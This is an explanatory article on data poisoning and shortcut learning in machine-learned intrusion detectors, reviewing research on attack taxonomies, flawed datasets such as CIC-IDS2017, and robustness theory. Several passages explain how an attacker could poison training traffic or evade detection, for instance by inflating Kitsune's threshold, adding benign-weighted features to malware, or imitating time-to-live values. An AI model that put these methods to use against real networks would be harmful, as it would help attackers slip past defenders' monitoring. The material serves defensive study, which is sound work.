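# Data poisoning of learned intrusion detectors trained on mixed or unreliable sources

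## How a learned intrusion detector is trained, and where an attacker can reach it

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when it finds signs of unauthorised use. The oldest kind compares all activity with signatures, which are patterns of known attacks written down by experts. Signatures miss attacks that nobody has described yet, and somebody has to keep them up to date, so researchers and vendors have turned to machine learning. A learned intrusion detector (from here on, a detector) labels new activity as hostile or benign, using a rule that a training program has inferred from examples. The activity may be network traffic, files, running processes or phone apps.

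A detector learns its rule from training examples, so anyone who can change the examples can change the rule. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records so that the trained detector behaves as the attacker wants. Good examples of attacks are scarce, and Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, observe that researchers often have to combine sources of varying quality. A source here means one supplier of training data, such as a company network, a laboratory testbed, an app market or a labelling service. Combining sources makes poisoning easier, because an attacker who can corrupt one may not need to touch the rest.

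### Two kinds of detector

A classifier learns from labelled examples of both hostile and benign activity. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write its training as a minimisation:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda \rho(f)$$

Here $x$ is a record and $y$ its label (1 for hostile, 0 for benign), $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $\rho$ is a penalty for complicated rules, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. Each training record adds one term to the sum, so an attacker who inserts a record also adds a term, and nothing in the formula distinguishes it from the terms for legitimate records. The method also assumes that future activity will resemble the training data, and an attacker who can influence either can make that assumption false.

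*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) studies attacks on detectors that label groups of connection log entries as malicious or not. The monitoring tool Zeek extracts these logs from recorded packets.

An anomaly detector learns from supposedly normal activity alone and flags whatever departs from it. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes one small enough to run on a router. For each arriving packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics on the recent traffic of the sender and of the connection, over five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute. It divides these statistics among a set of autoencoders, small neural networks that compress their input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary traffic reconstructs ordinary traffic well and unusual traffic badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a measure of how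 unusual the traffic is. A final autoencoder turns the errors of the others into a single score $s$. During training, Kitsune stores the largest score, $\phi$. Afterwards, it raises an alert whenever $s \geq \phi\beta$, where $\beta$ is a safety margin of 1 or more that the operator chooses.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to label the data, but the training traffic has to be clean. Axelsson warned as early as 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that an attacker might teach such a system to treat his activities as ordinary.

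### From packet to verdict

A training record begins when a sensor, typically at the network's border, copies passing packets. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe how an organisation that runs its own detector might build a training set, taking benign examples from its everyday traffic and hostile ones from simulated attacks or outside security feeds. Anyone who exchanges packets with the monitored network can therefore influence the traffic used for training. This influence is limited because routers along the way can alter an attacker's packets and change their timing and order.

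Next, a program condenses the packets into features. For network detectors, these usually describe a flow, which is a summary of one conversation that includes its duration, packet counts and timing. There is no standard list of features. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) surveys 89 public datasets, some with 10 to 15 features and others with more than 100. An attacker with write access to the extraction program or the table it fills can change features directly, which researchers call a feature-space attack. Without that access, he has to change the traffic itself, for example by making his malware pause between messages to lengthen a flow. This is called a problem-space attack. Apruzzese and colleagues regard feature-space access as one of the least realistic assumptions in the literature, yet all three poisoning studies they list from 2010 to 2019 rely on it. Editing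 a table of features can also produce flows that no network could carry, such as one with a packet above the 64-kilobyte limit.

A classifier then needs a label for every record. Labeling is hard even for honest people, because experts disagree, detection tools contradict one another, and an infected machine still sends plenty of legitimate traffic. For malware, researchers commonly take labels from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products, but Arp and colleagues caution that these verdicts are not always consistent. To change a label directly, an attacker needs write access to the stored labels or influence over whoever assigns them, but submitting a file for others to label takes much less access. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes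 this as the realistic case for malware, where attackers upload files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures or some other outside process decide the labels.

Pooling then combines the data from all sources into one training set and discards the record of which source supplied what. At this stage the attacker can be a dishonest supplier or somebody who has broken into an honest one. An outsider may not need to break in. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish attackers who send corrupted samples straight to a data collector from those who leave them on the web for an automated collector to pick up. A security vendor's training set is an especially valuable target, because corrupting it once could affect every customer who runs the product.

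An attacker who controls only data mostly can't tamper with the training process itself, because that requires access to the source code, the random number generator or a third-party library. But the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert, is often computed from the data, so the attacker can influence it. Kitsune's threshold $\phi$ is the maximum score in the training traffic, so a single odd packet there can raise it permanently.

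Once the detector is in service, an attacker can still alter his own traffic so that the trained rule mislabels it. This is evasion, which, unlike poisoning, leaves the rule unchanged. Retraining makes this distinction less clear, because operators update the detector on recent traffic as networks change, and what an attacker sends today may become a training record next month.

### How much access attackers really have

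Specialists disagree about how often an attacker could poison a network detector's training data. *SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on such systems, holds that outsiders do not usually reach the training phase, because developers work in secure environments with thoroughly verified traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues largely agree. They assume an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network, but the training data sits on a restricted machine elsewhere, or with a vendor he would have to compromise separately. They concede that retraining gives him indirect write access to that data, but they call the strategy unfeasible because he cannot know that his traffic entered the training set unless he can also read it.

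An attacker would like to be certain that his traffic will enter the training data, but he doesn't need to be if sending it takes few resources. Barreno and colleagues wrote that an attacker's main difficulty with spam filters is getting his messages into the training data, and that many filters train on every message available.

Vassilev and colleagues agree that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world, but they list several cases, including mass mailings meant to mistrain Gmail's spam filter and a batch of near-identical ransomware samples that led to the misclassification of that ransomware family through VirusTotal. In each case, the operators were continuously updating the system on newly received data. None of the cases involves a detector of network flows.

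Experiments suggest that very little poisoned data can be enough to compromise a system that learns from live traffic. In *WAPP* (2026), a web firewall learned from unfiltered requests what a username field may contain. Its protection degraded when 0.2% of the training traffic was poisoned and broke down at 0.5%, or roughly two and five poisoned requests alongside 990 benign ones. *WAPP* inserted those requests as if they had already passed the existing filters unflagged, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could get them into the training data.

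The disagreement therefore arises largely because people have different kinds of detector in mind. An outsider has little opportunity to poison a detector that its owners trained once, on traffic they recorded and checked themselves. If the detector learns from live traffic or from outside suppliers, an attacker may need no more access than ordinary use of the network or the upload form.

### Kinds of attack

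The vocabulary for these attacks goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006). They used a network intrusion detector as their running example and sorted attacks along three axes, a scheme they refined in a 2010 paper.

One way to classify attacks is by their influence on training. A causative attack, now usually called poisoning, alters the training data. An exploratory attack, such as evasion, probes or exploits the trained detector without altering that data.

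Attacks also differ in the kind of harm they cause. An integrity attack makes hostile activity pass as benign. An availability attack makes the detector useless, usually through false alarms or a general loss of accuracy. It might cause the detector to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off. The definition of availability narrowed slightly between the two papers, from any flood of errors, including missed attacks, in 2006 to mainly false alarms in 2010.

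The last axis, specificity, runs from targeted to indiscriminate. In a targeted integrity attack, the attacker wants to get one particular exploit past the detector, while in an indiscriminate one, any working exploit will do. Availability attacks can also be targeted. For example, a merchant might want a competitor's customers blocked as intruders. Two options on each of the three axes give eight classes of attack, four of which are poisoning.

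NIST's taxonomy instead divides poisoning into four types. Availability poisoning degrades the detector's overall performance. Targeted poisoning changes the verdict on a small number of chosen samples. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, so the attacker has to control some later inputs as well as some of the training data. Model poisoning alters the trained model directly rather than through the data, mostly in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in updates. Targeted and backdoor poisoning are both integrity attacks in the older scheme, but the two schemes don't match exactly. In one attack on industrial control systems, the attacker imitates faulty sensor signals during retraining so that real attacks later go unnoticed. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability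 attack, but it is an integrity attack by the definitions used here.

Attacks also differ in which part of a record the attacker can change. In label flipping, he supplies or edits records so that they carry the wrong label. In a clean-label attack, he controls the features but somebody else assigns the label, as with files uploaded to VirusTotal. Clean-label attacks usually need more records but less access. The attacker's poisoning budget is the amount of training data he controls. It is best stated as both a share and a number of records, since poisoning 1% of a small dataset takes far fewer records than poisoning 1% of a vendor's large collection.

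### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of hostile activity it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of benign activity it wrongly flags. Even a small false-positive rate is harmful because intrusions are rare.

Suppose a network produces a million flows in a day, of which 20 are hostile. These are the proportions that Axelsson used for the log records of a small installation with two intrusions a day. Give the detector perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches all 20 hostile flows and also flags about 10,000 benign ones, so an analyst who opens an alert has a chance of 1 in 500 of finding an attack. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of flows that are hostile, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are genuine (the precision) is

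$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.00002, the false-positive rate dominates the result:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Genuine share of alerts at full recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 67% |

Recall matters far less. In the last row, cutting it from 100% to 70% lowers the genuine share only to 58%.

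This arithmetic favours an availability attacker. Moving the detector from the bottom row to the middle one gives analysts a hundred times as many false alarms, and they will probably stop reading them. Yet accuracy, the share of all flows labelled correctly, falls only from 99.999% to 99.9%. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, but when so few flows are hostile, defenders need to watch precision rather than accuracy to see it.

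Most of the measurements come from a few public datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain that most public collections hold traffic emulated in a testbed, because recordings of real networks contain confidential material and are hard to label. CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains five days of simulated office traffic and attacks. Later researchers found errors in it. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is a larger successor that the same institute built with Canada's Communications Security Establishment on Amazon's cloud. UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, mixes normal traffic with nine families of synthetic attack. CICIoT2023 records 33 attacks on a network of 105 internet-connected devices. Drebin is a collection of Android apps rather than network traffic. It includes 5,560 malicious apps and lists features such as the permissions each app requests.

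## What merging data from unequal sources does to a detector

Pooling can spoil a detector even when nobody attacks it. Sources differ in their equipment, users, software and recording tools, and usually in their share of attacks. For example, a company network supplies mostly benign traffic, while a testbed built to record attacks supplies mostly hostile traffic. After pooling, anything that distinguishes the two networks also predicts the label. The source is a confounder, a third factor that is tied to both the features and the label and so creates a link between them. Training only minimises errors on the pooled records, so it can't separate such a link from a real sign of attack.

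Deleting the record of which source supplied what leaves the problem in place, because packet timing, port numbers and similar details still show where a flow came from. The detector can still use those details, while the people checking it lose the information about sources.

### A worked example

Suppose network A supplies 9,000 benign flows and 1,000 attacks, and network B supplies 1,000 benign flows and 9,000 attacks. Take a rule that flags every flow from B and nothing from A:

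| | Network A | Network B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign flows | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attack flows | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The rule is 90% accurate on pooled test data, yet it catches no attacks in network A and flags all the legitimate traffic in network B. Calculating recall and the false-positive rate for each network exposes the fault, but calculating accuracy for each doesn't, because it is 90% in both.

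Training may well produce this rule instead of a genuine one. Suppose that a real sign of attack appears in 60% of attacks and 10% of benign flows in both networks. A rule that uses only this sign is 75% accurate, which is less accurate than the source rule. Even when a rule can use both the source and the sign, the most accurate one ignores the sign. In A, 600 attacks and 900 benign flows have the sign, so calling all of these flows benign makes fewer errors than flagging them. In B, 3,600 attacks and 900 benign flows lack the sign, so flagging them all makes fewer errors.

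Bayes' theorem gives the general condition. If $s$ is the source and $x$ is behaviour that looks the same in every source, then

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x,s)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x,s)}=\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid s)}{P(\text{benign}\mid s)}\times\frac{P(x\mid \text{attack})}{P(x\mid \text{benign})}$$

The rule with the fewest errors flags a flow when the left side exceeds 1. The first factor on the right is 1/9 in A and 9 in B. A flow from A therefore raises an alert only if its behaviour is more than nine times as common in attacks as in benign traffic, and the sign above is only six times as common. Weighing the source this way would make sense if nine in ten of B's flows were hostile in everyday use, but the share of attacks in a training set mostly reflects how people collected the data.

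### Android apps and a merged recording

Arp and colleagues measured this effect on Android malware. Researchers often take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources. About 80% of a random sample comes from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus products flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores this difference will get benign apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

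To see how much it matters, they built two datasets around the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained a linear classifier on each, using the features of two published detectors, Opseqs and Drebin (which shares its name with the dataset).

| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
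|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| Drebin | Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Opseqs | Recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| Opseqs | Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |

With Drebin's features, the share of malware that the classifier missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, because ten in eleven apps were benign.

The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict. An app that contains this address probably came from Google Play, which is a fact about its origin rather than its behaviour. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall in recall, because malware on Google Play has already got past Google's checks and so may be harder to detect for reasons unrelated to pooling.

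Merged data can also make an anomaly detector look better than it is, even though its training data contains no attacks. Arp and colleagues examined a recording published with the Kitsune detector. It covers 119 minutes of traffic from three PCs and nine smaller devices during an outbreak of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. All benign traffic stops when the attack starts at minute 74, which suggests that somebody joined separate recordings.

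Arp and colleagues tried a rule that only counted packets in a ten-second window and raised an alert when the count left its usual range. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of the hostile packets. Kitsune, a far more complex detector, caught 88.2%. Kitsune may still be good at detecting other attacks, but this recording is poor evidence for it.

These problems are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that in 90% of them the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem.

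### Faulty labels and faulty flows

A dataset from a single testbed can contain similar shortcuts, because the programs that extract and label flows introduce artifacts. The best-documented case is CIC-IDS2017. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that 29% of the network intrusion detection papers they collected from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023 used it, more than used any other public dataset. Most of those papers used the original version, which has known errors.

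*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, retraces how the dataset's creators turned packets into labelled flows. The extraction program ended a flow as soon as one side of the connection signalled that it had nothing more to send, although a connection is finished only when both sides have done so. The last few packets therefore became a separate flow with the same label as the real one. These leftover flows make up 25.9% of the dataset.

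The labels are also faulty, because the creators marked every flow between an attacking machine and its victim as hostile if it fell within a certain time window, regardless of what the flow did. For example, the machine controlling the botnet refused two in three connections from infected computers. These failed connections carried no hostile content, but the dataset labels them as botnet attacks.

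Engelen and colleagues repaired the dataset by first fixing the extraction program, then relabeling as benign most of the attack flows in which the machine that opened the connection sent no data. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each version of the dataset. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

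| Attack | Flows before | Flows after both repairs | F1, original | F1, extraction fixed | F1, labels fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on websites | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 on all three versions, so accuracy alone showed no difference between them. Fixing only the extraction helped little, and the botnet score fell. Most of the improvement came from correcting the labels. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by the packets that reset a connection, so it was detecting refused connections.

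The gains probably overstate how much the detector improved. The relabelling changed the test data as well as the training data, so part of the improvement comes from an easier test. The cross-site scripting score is also based on only about seven flows, because the rest of the 27 were not in the test set.

CIC-IDS2017 isn't unusually bad. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found many more errors in it and in its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The datasets' creators made mistakes in staging the attacks, computing the features, assigning the labels and documenting the work. Liu and colleagues concluded that these errors cast doubt on the findings of many publications.

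In *Pillars of Sand*, Engelen, Flood and colleagues checked 67 classes of attack by hand across five datasets, including these two and UNSW-NB15. In 41 classes, some fault affected more than half of the flows. The most common fault was repetitive attack traffic, which makes the attack too easy to recognise. Wrong labels affected most flows in six classes and some flows in another 14. They also found almost no overlap between hostile and benign traffic. For virtually every class, a neural network needed no more than 200 examples to reach 95% accuracy. Real attackers try to blend in, so high scores on such data are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch them.

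### Testing a detector on another network

A good way to expose a shortcut is to train a detector on one network and test it on another. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this with random forests on UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) trains four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from a testbed of industrial and household devices, and tests them on two other networks.

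| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Score at home | Score on the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | 95.1% accuracy | 38.1% accuracy |
| Hossain and colleagues | TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | 99.8% accuracy | 39.5% accuracy |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | Gotham 2025 | F1 of 0.97 | F1 of 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Hakim and colleagues | Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | F1 of 0.97 | F1 of 0.09 to 0.13 |

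Part of the drop in performance that Hossain and colleagues report may come from their method. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, they used all of its features, but across datasets they could use only the seven that both share, and they give no same-dataset score on those seven. One cross-dataset result looks much better, but only because the model flagged nearly everything and most of the test records are attacks. In that test, logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached 77.8% accuracy on TON_IoT after training on UNSW-NB15, and its precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 100%.

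Hakim and colleagues used the same 16 features throughout, filling in zeros for the four that WUSTL-IIoT-2021 lacks. On that network, 5% to 7% of the flows the models flagged were hostile. Since 7.3% of all its flows were hostile, picking flows at random would have done at least as well. When they tested on a sample with a much larger share of attacks, F1 rose to between 0.39 and 0.53, so a test set with too many attacks can hide the fact that a detector is useless.

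Hakim and colleagues also tried to remove a known shortcut, the destination port, which alone gave 70% to 100% accuracy on popular datasets in an experiment described by Goldschmidt and Chudá. They replaced port numbers with four broad categories, one of which was "no port", but the models came to rely on the categories instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurs in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training network but in only 0.4% and 0.1% in the other two networks.

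Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, found a shortcut in the time-to-live counter that every packet carries. The sender's operating system sets the counter to a standard value, such as 64 or 128, and each router on the way lowers it by one. In UNSW-NB15, the benign and hostile traffic came from different machines, so the counter shows which machine sent a flow. The source is a confounder here even though nobody merged two datasets.

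They removed suspicious features in stages and measured how well a detector carried over between UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018:

| Features removed | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Time to live | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| Also packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| Also three features of the TCP protocol | 0.997 | 0.81 |

The score on the same dataset does not show which version would work on another. Removing some of the suspicious features even made the results slightly worse. The 0.81 is probably optimistic, because Atif and Ali used the score on the other dataset to choose which features to remove. It also corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 27%, which is far too high for a real network.

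A more powerful model didn't solve the problem. Atif and Ali also tested RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on flows written as text. It matched a conventional tree-based classifier on the same dataset. On the other dataset, its F1 was 15 points lower and its false-positive rate was 78%.

### When merging is worth it

Despite these risks, operators have reason to use data from other networks, because examples of attacks are scarce and a detector often misses attacks unlike those in its training data. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue for borrowing attacks from other networks. Their framework, XeNIDS, takes all benign traffic from the protected network and adds hostile traffic from other datasets. They reason that benign traffic is different in every network, while an attack behaves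 in much the same way everywhere. For example, a computer in a botnet contacts its controller at intervals whatever network it is on.

In one study of six public datasets, researchers trained a separate random forest for each type of attack. The detector trained on CTU-13, a botnet dataset, had an F1 of about 99% on that dataset's attacks. Its F1 fell by 20% on botnets from other datasets and was only 38% on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops responding. When the researchers added the other datasets' attacks to the training data, F1 returned to 99% with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The detector then covered many more attacks without any new labeling.

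The low false-positive rate is fairly credible because the benign test traffic came from the network to be protected. The high F1 is less credible because, in both the training and test data, every benign flow came from that network and every borrowed attack came from elsewhere. In this extreme version of the worked example, a detector could score 99% just by recognising traffic from other networks.

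Apruzzese and colleagues took precautions against this. They replaced addresses with a label for whether each machine was inside or outside the network, grouped the ports into ranges, and put all durations in the same unit. The results of Hakim and colleagues suggest that grouping the ports isn't enough. Apruzzese and colleagues also compared the detectors they trained for one botnet, Rbot, in four different networks. The detectors relied on largely different features, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some had learned marks of the data's source. They write that a network's owner would have to infect his own machines with the botnet and see whether the detector caught it to settle the question.

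Goldschmidt and Chudá are more sceptical and advise against mixing datasets unless it is necessary. If it is, they set three conditions:

- The data should come from similar periods.
- It should come from similar networks.
- The researcher should replay all of it in one local environment and record it again there.

Replaying gives all the traffic the same timing conditions but leaves packet contents unchanged, so differences between Windows and Linux machines, for instance, would remain. Most replay tools also can't reproduce attacks in which each side responds to the other. Goldschmidt and Chudá therefore recommend also testing the detector on data from a single source.

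Another remedy, if every source contains both benign and hostile records, is to give each source the same share of attacks. In the worked example, this could mean keeping 1,000 benign flows and 1,000 attacks from each network. The source rule then scores 50%, no better than chance, while the genuine sign of attack still scores 75%. This discards 16,000 of the 20,000 flows, but giving the rarer records more weight instead would avoid discarding any. Neither method works when all the attacks come from other networks, because the home network then has no attacks to keep or weight. Even a few simulated attacks on the home network would help, if only for testing the detector.

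Balancing the sources, or checking recall in each of them, requires a record of where the data came from. That record matters even more if a source may be corrupt, because no method can learn robustly from the pooled data alone.

Retraining the detector with labelled data from a new network can also adapt it to that network, but this takes work and doesn't always succeed. Hakim and colleagues retrained their decision tree on the original data plus 14,805 labelled records from Gotham 2025, and its F1 score on Gotham 2025 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One of their neural networks didn't improve no matter how much of the Gotham data they gave it.

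### How an attacker can use the shortcut

If a detector has learned to recognise sources, an attacker can exploit this without poisoning anything. In the worked example, the detector flags nothing in network A, so an attacker inside A doesn't have to do anything special, while an attacker elsewhere has to make his traffic look as if it came from A.

How hard this is depends on the feature. The linear classifier that Arp and colleagues trained adds up a weight $w_j$ for every feature $x_j$ that an app contains, and flags the app if the total exceeds a threshold $t$:

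$$\sum_j w_j x_j > t$$

A feature that counts towards a benign verdict, such as play.google.com, has a negative weight. Adding it to a malicious app lowers the app's total score by the same amount whatever else the app does, and the malware still works as before. An app that was above the threshold by less than that amount now passes as benign. Arp and colleagues didn't try this, so their experiment doesn't show how many apps would get through. They warn that a detector that relies on only a few features may be easier to evade.

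The sender of network traffic chooses the starting value of the time-to-live counter and often the port, so these are easy to imitate. Timing is harder to imitate because routers along the path alter it. The attacker also has to know or guess which source the detector treats as benign. The guess is easy if the operator followed the usual practice of taking benign traffic from their own network and attacks from outside. In that case, an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network can send traffic that resembles the benign source without imitating it.

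Making a detector work across networks doesn't necessarily make it harder to evade. Hakim and colleagues altered 100 records from the home network to mislead each of their models. Accuracy fell to 6% for the two that had done best on Gotham 2025, while the other two kept about half of theirs. This was a single run on a small sample, but Atif and Ali found a similar mismatch. When they altered the hostile flows to evade detection, RoBERTa, which had done badly on the other network, beat the tree-based classifier by about 17 points of F1.

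## Why sensitivity to training data helps an attacker

A detector's sensitivity is how much its verdicts can change when a given number of training records change. If changing a few records can reverse a verdict, an attacker needs to control only those few. The mean, for example, is more sensitive than the median to one false reading. Ninety-nine readings of 10 and one false reading of 1,000 have a mean of 19.9 and a median of 10. Raising the false reading to a million increases the mean to about 10,010 but leaves the median at 10.

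Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest share of records that someone must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. For 100 readings, it is 1% for the mean and 50% for the median. Kitsune's alert threshold has the same breakdown point as the mean because it is the maximum of the training scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile would hold until about 1% of those scores were false.

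An attacker can do damage well before the breakdown point. Replacing the ten lowest of the readings 1 to 100 with 1,000 raises the median from 50.5 to 60.5 and the mean to about 150. A detector's verdict also has only two values, so it can't be pushed arbitrarily far. For a detector, the number of records needed to flip a verdict is a more useful measure than the breakdown point.

### One random change and many chosen ones

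Learning theorists have long studied a related property called stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the best-known version, uniform stability, in 2002. In the notation of *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (2020), a training method $A$ has uniform stability $\beta$ if

$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \leq \beta$$

for every record $z$ and any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record. Here $A(S)$ is the detector trained on $S$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

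Theorists use stability to prove that a rule that does well on its training data will also do well on new data of the same kind, but stability is less useful against poisoning. Under uniform stability, replacing any one training record changes the penalty by at most $\beta$, so $k$ replacements can change it by at most $k\beta$. For many training methods, $\beta$ shrinks as the training set grows, for example as $10/n$ for $n$ records. But an attacker who controls 5% of the data makes $0.05n$ replacements, so the bound stays at 0.5 however much data the operator collects.

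Other versions of stability consider only a typical change. On-average stability, which *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) uses for image classifiers, averages the effect of replacing one record with a fresh random one. A random replacement will rarely hit the few records on which a particular verdict depends, but an attacker can target them. Similar performance on training data and new data doesn't rule out poisoning either. Wang and colleagues explain that some poisoning attacks narrow the gap between the two, because the poisoned data contains easy patterns that clean data lacks.

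Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, define a stricter property, prediction stability. It lets the attacker choose his changes after seeing the input $x$ that he wants the detector to misjudge, and it lets him change up to a share $\eta$ of the $n$ records. If $f_S$ is the detector trained on $S$, the share of inputs open to attack is

$$P_{S,x}\big[\,f_{S'}(x) \neq f_S(x) \text{ for some } S' \text{ within } \eta n \text{ changes of } S\,\big]$$

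Measured this way, sensitivity helps an attacker by definition, because he can flip only those verdicts that some change to the training data within his budget would flip. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so the error rate under attack is at most the ordinary error rate plus the share of verdicts that he could flip.

Hanneke and colleagues also proved that if some rule of the kind the detector can learn would label everything correctly, the best achievable error rate under attack is proportional to $d\eta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of records that rules of this kind can label in every possible way. For a linear rule on 82 features, $d$ is 83, so an attacker who controls 0.1% of the records makes $d\eta$ about 8%. The actual error rate could differ from this figure, because the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified and its lower limit concerns the least favourable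 data. The limit doesn't depend on $n$, so collecting more data doesn't remove it if the attacker's share stays the same.

### Estimating the effect of one record

Nobody can retrain a detector for every possible change to its data, but the influence function estimates the effect of a single record without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from older work in statistics.

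Let $\theta$ stand for the detector's adjustable numbers, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the penalty on record $z$. Training finds the value $\hat\theta$ that minimises the average penalty $R(\theta)$. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ the slope is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

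Write $\Delta$ for the shift $\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, which measures its curvature. The slope of $R$ at the old minimum was zero, so to first order it is now $H\Delta$. Ignoring terms much smaller than $\epsilon$ gives

$$H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

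If $s(x,\theta)$ is the score that the detector gives an input $x$, the chain rule turns this shift into a change of score. Adding one record to a training set of $n$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, so the score changes by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta s(x,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The detector's decision changes if this moves the score across the alert threshold. The last factor is large for records that the detector gets badly wrong, so outliers and mislabelled records have the most influence. The inverse of $H$ is large in directions where the other records hardly vary and so do little to constrain the model.

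For the mean, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the curvature is 1, and the influence of a reading $z$ is $z - \hat\theta$. Adding a reading of 1,000 to 99 readings of 10 should move the mean by 990/99, or 10, and the true change is 9.9. A larger false reading would move the mean further. The median comes from the penalty $|\theta - z|$, whose slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a reading of a million moves the median no further than a reading of 11.

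Koh and Liang checked the estimate against retraining on images of digits. The two matched closely for logistic regression, and their correlation was still 0.86 for a neural network that had not converged. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss function has a kink, the estimate was far too large until they smoothed the kink. A decision tree has no gradients, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly.

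An attacker usually controls a group of records, and adding up their separate influences can misestimate their combined effect. If he adds 99 readings of 1,000 to 99 readings that average 10, the summed influences predict that the mean will rise by 990, but it rises by 495. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that such sums correlated well with the true effects of groups in real datasets, even when they were far off in size. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general.

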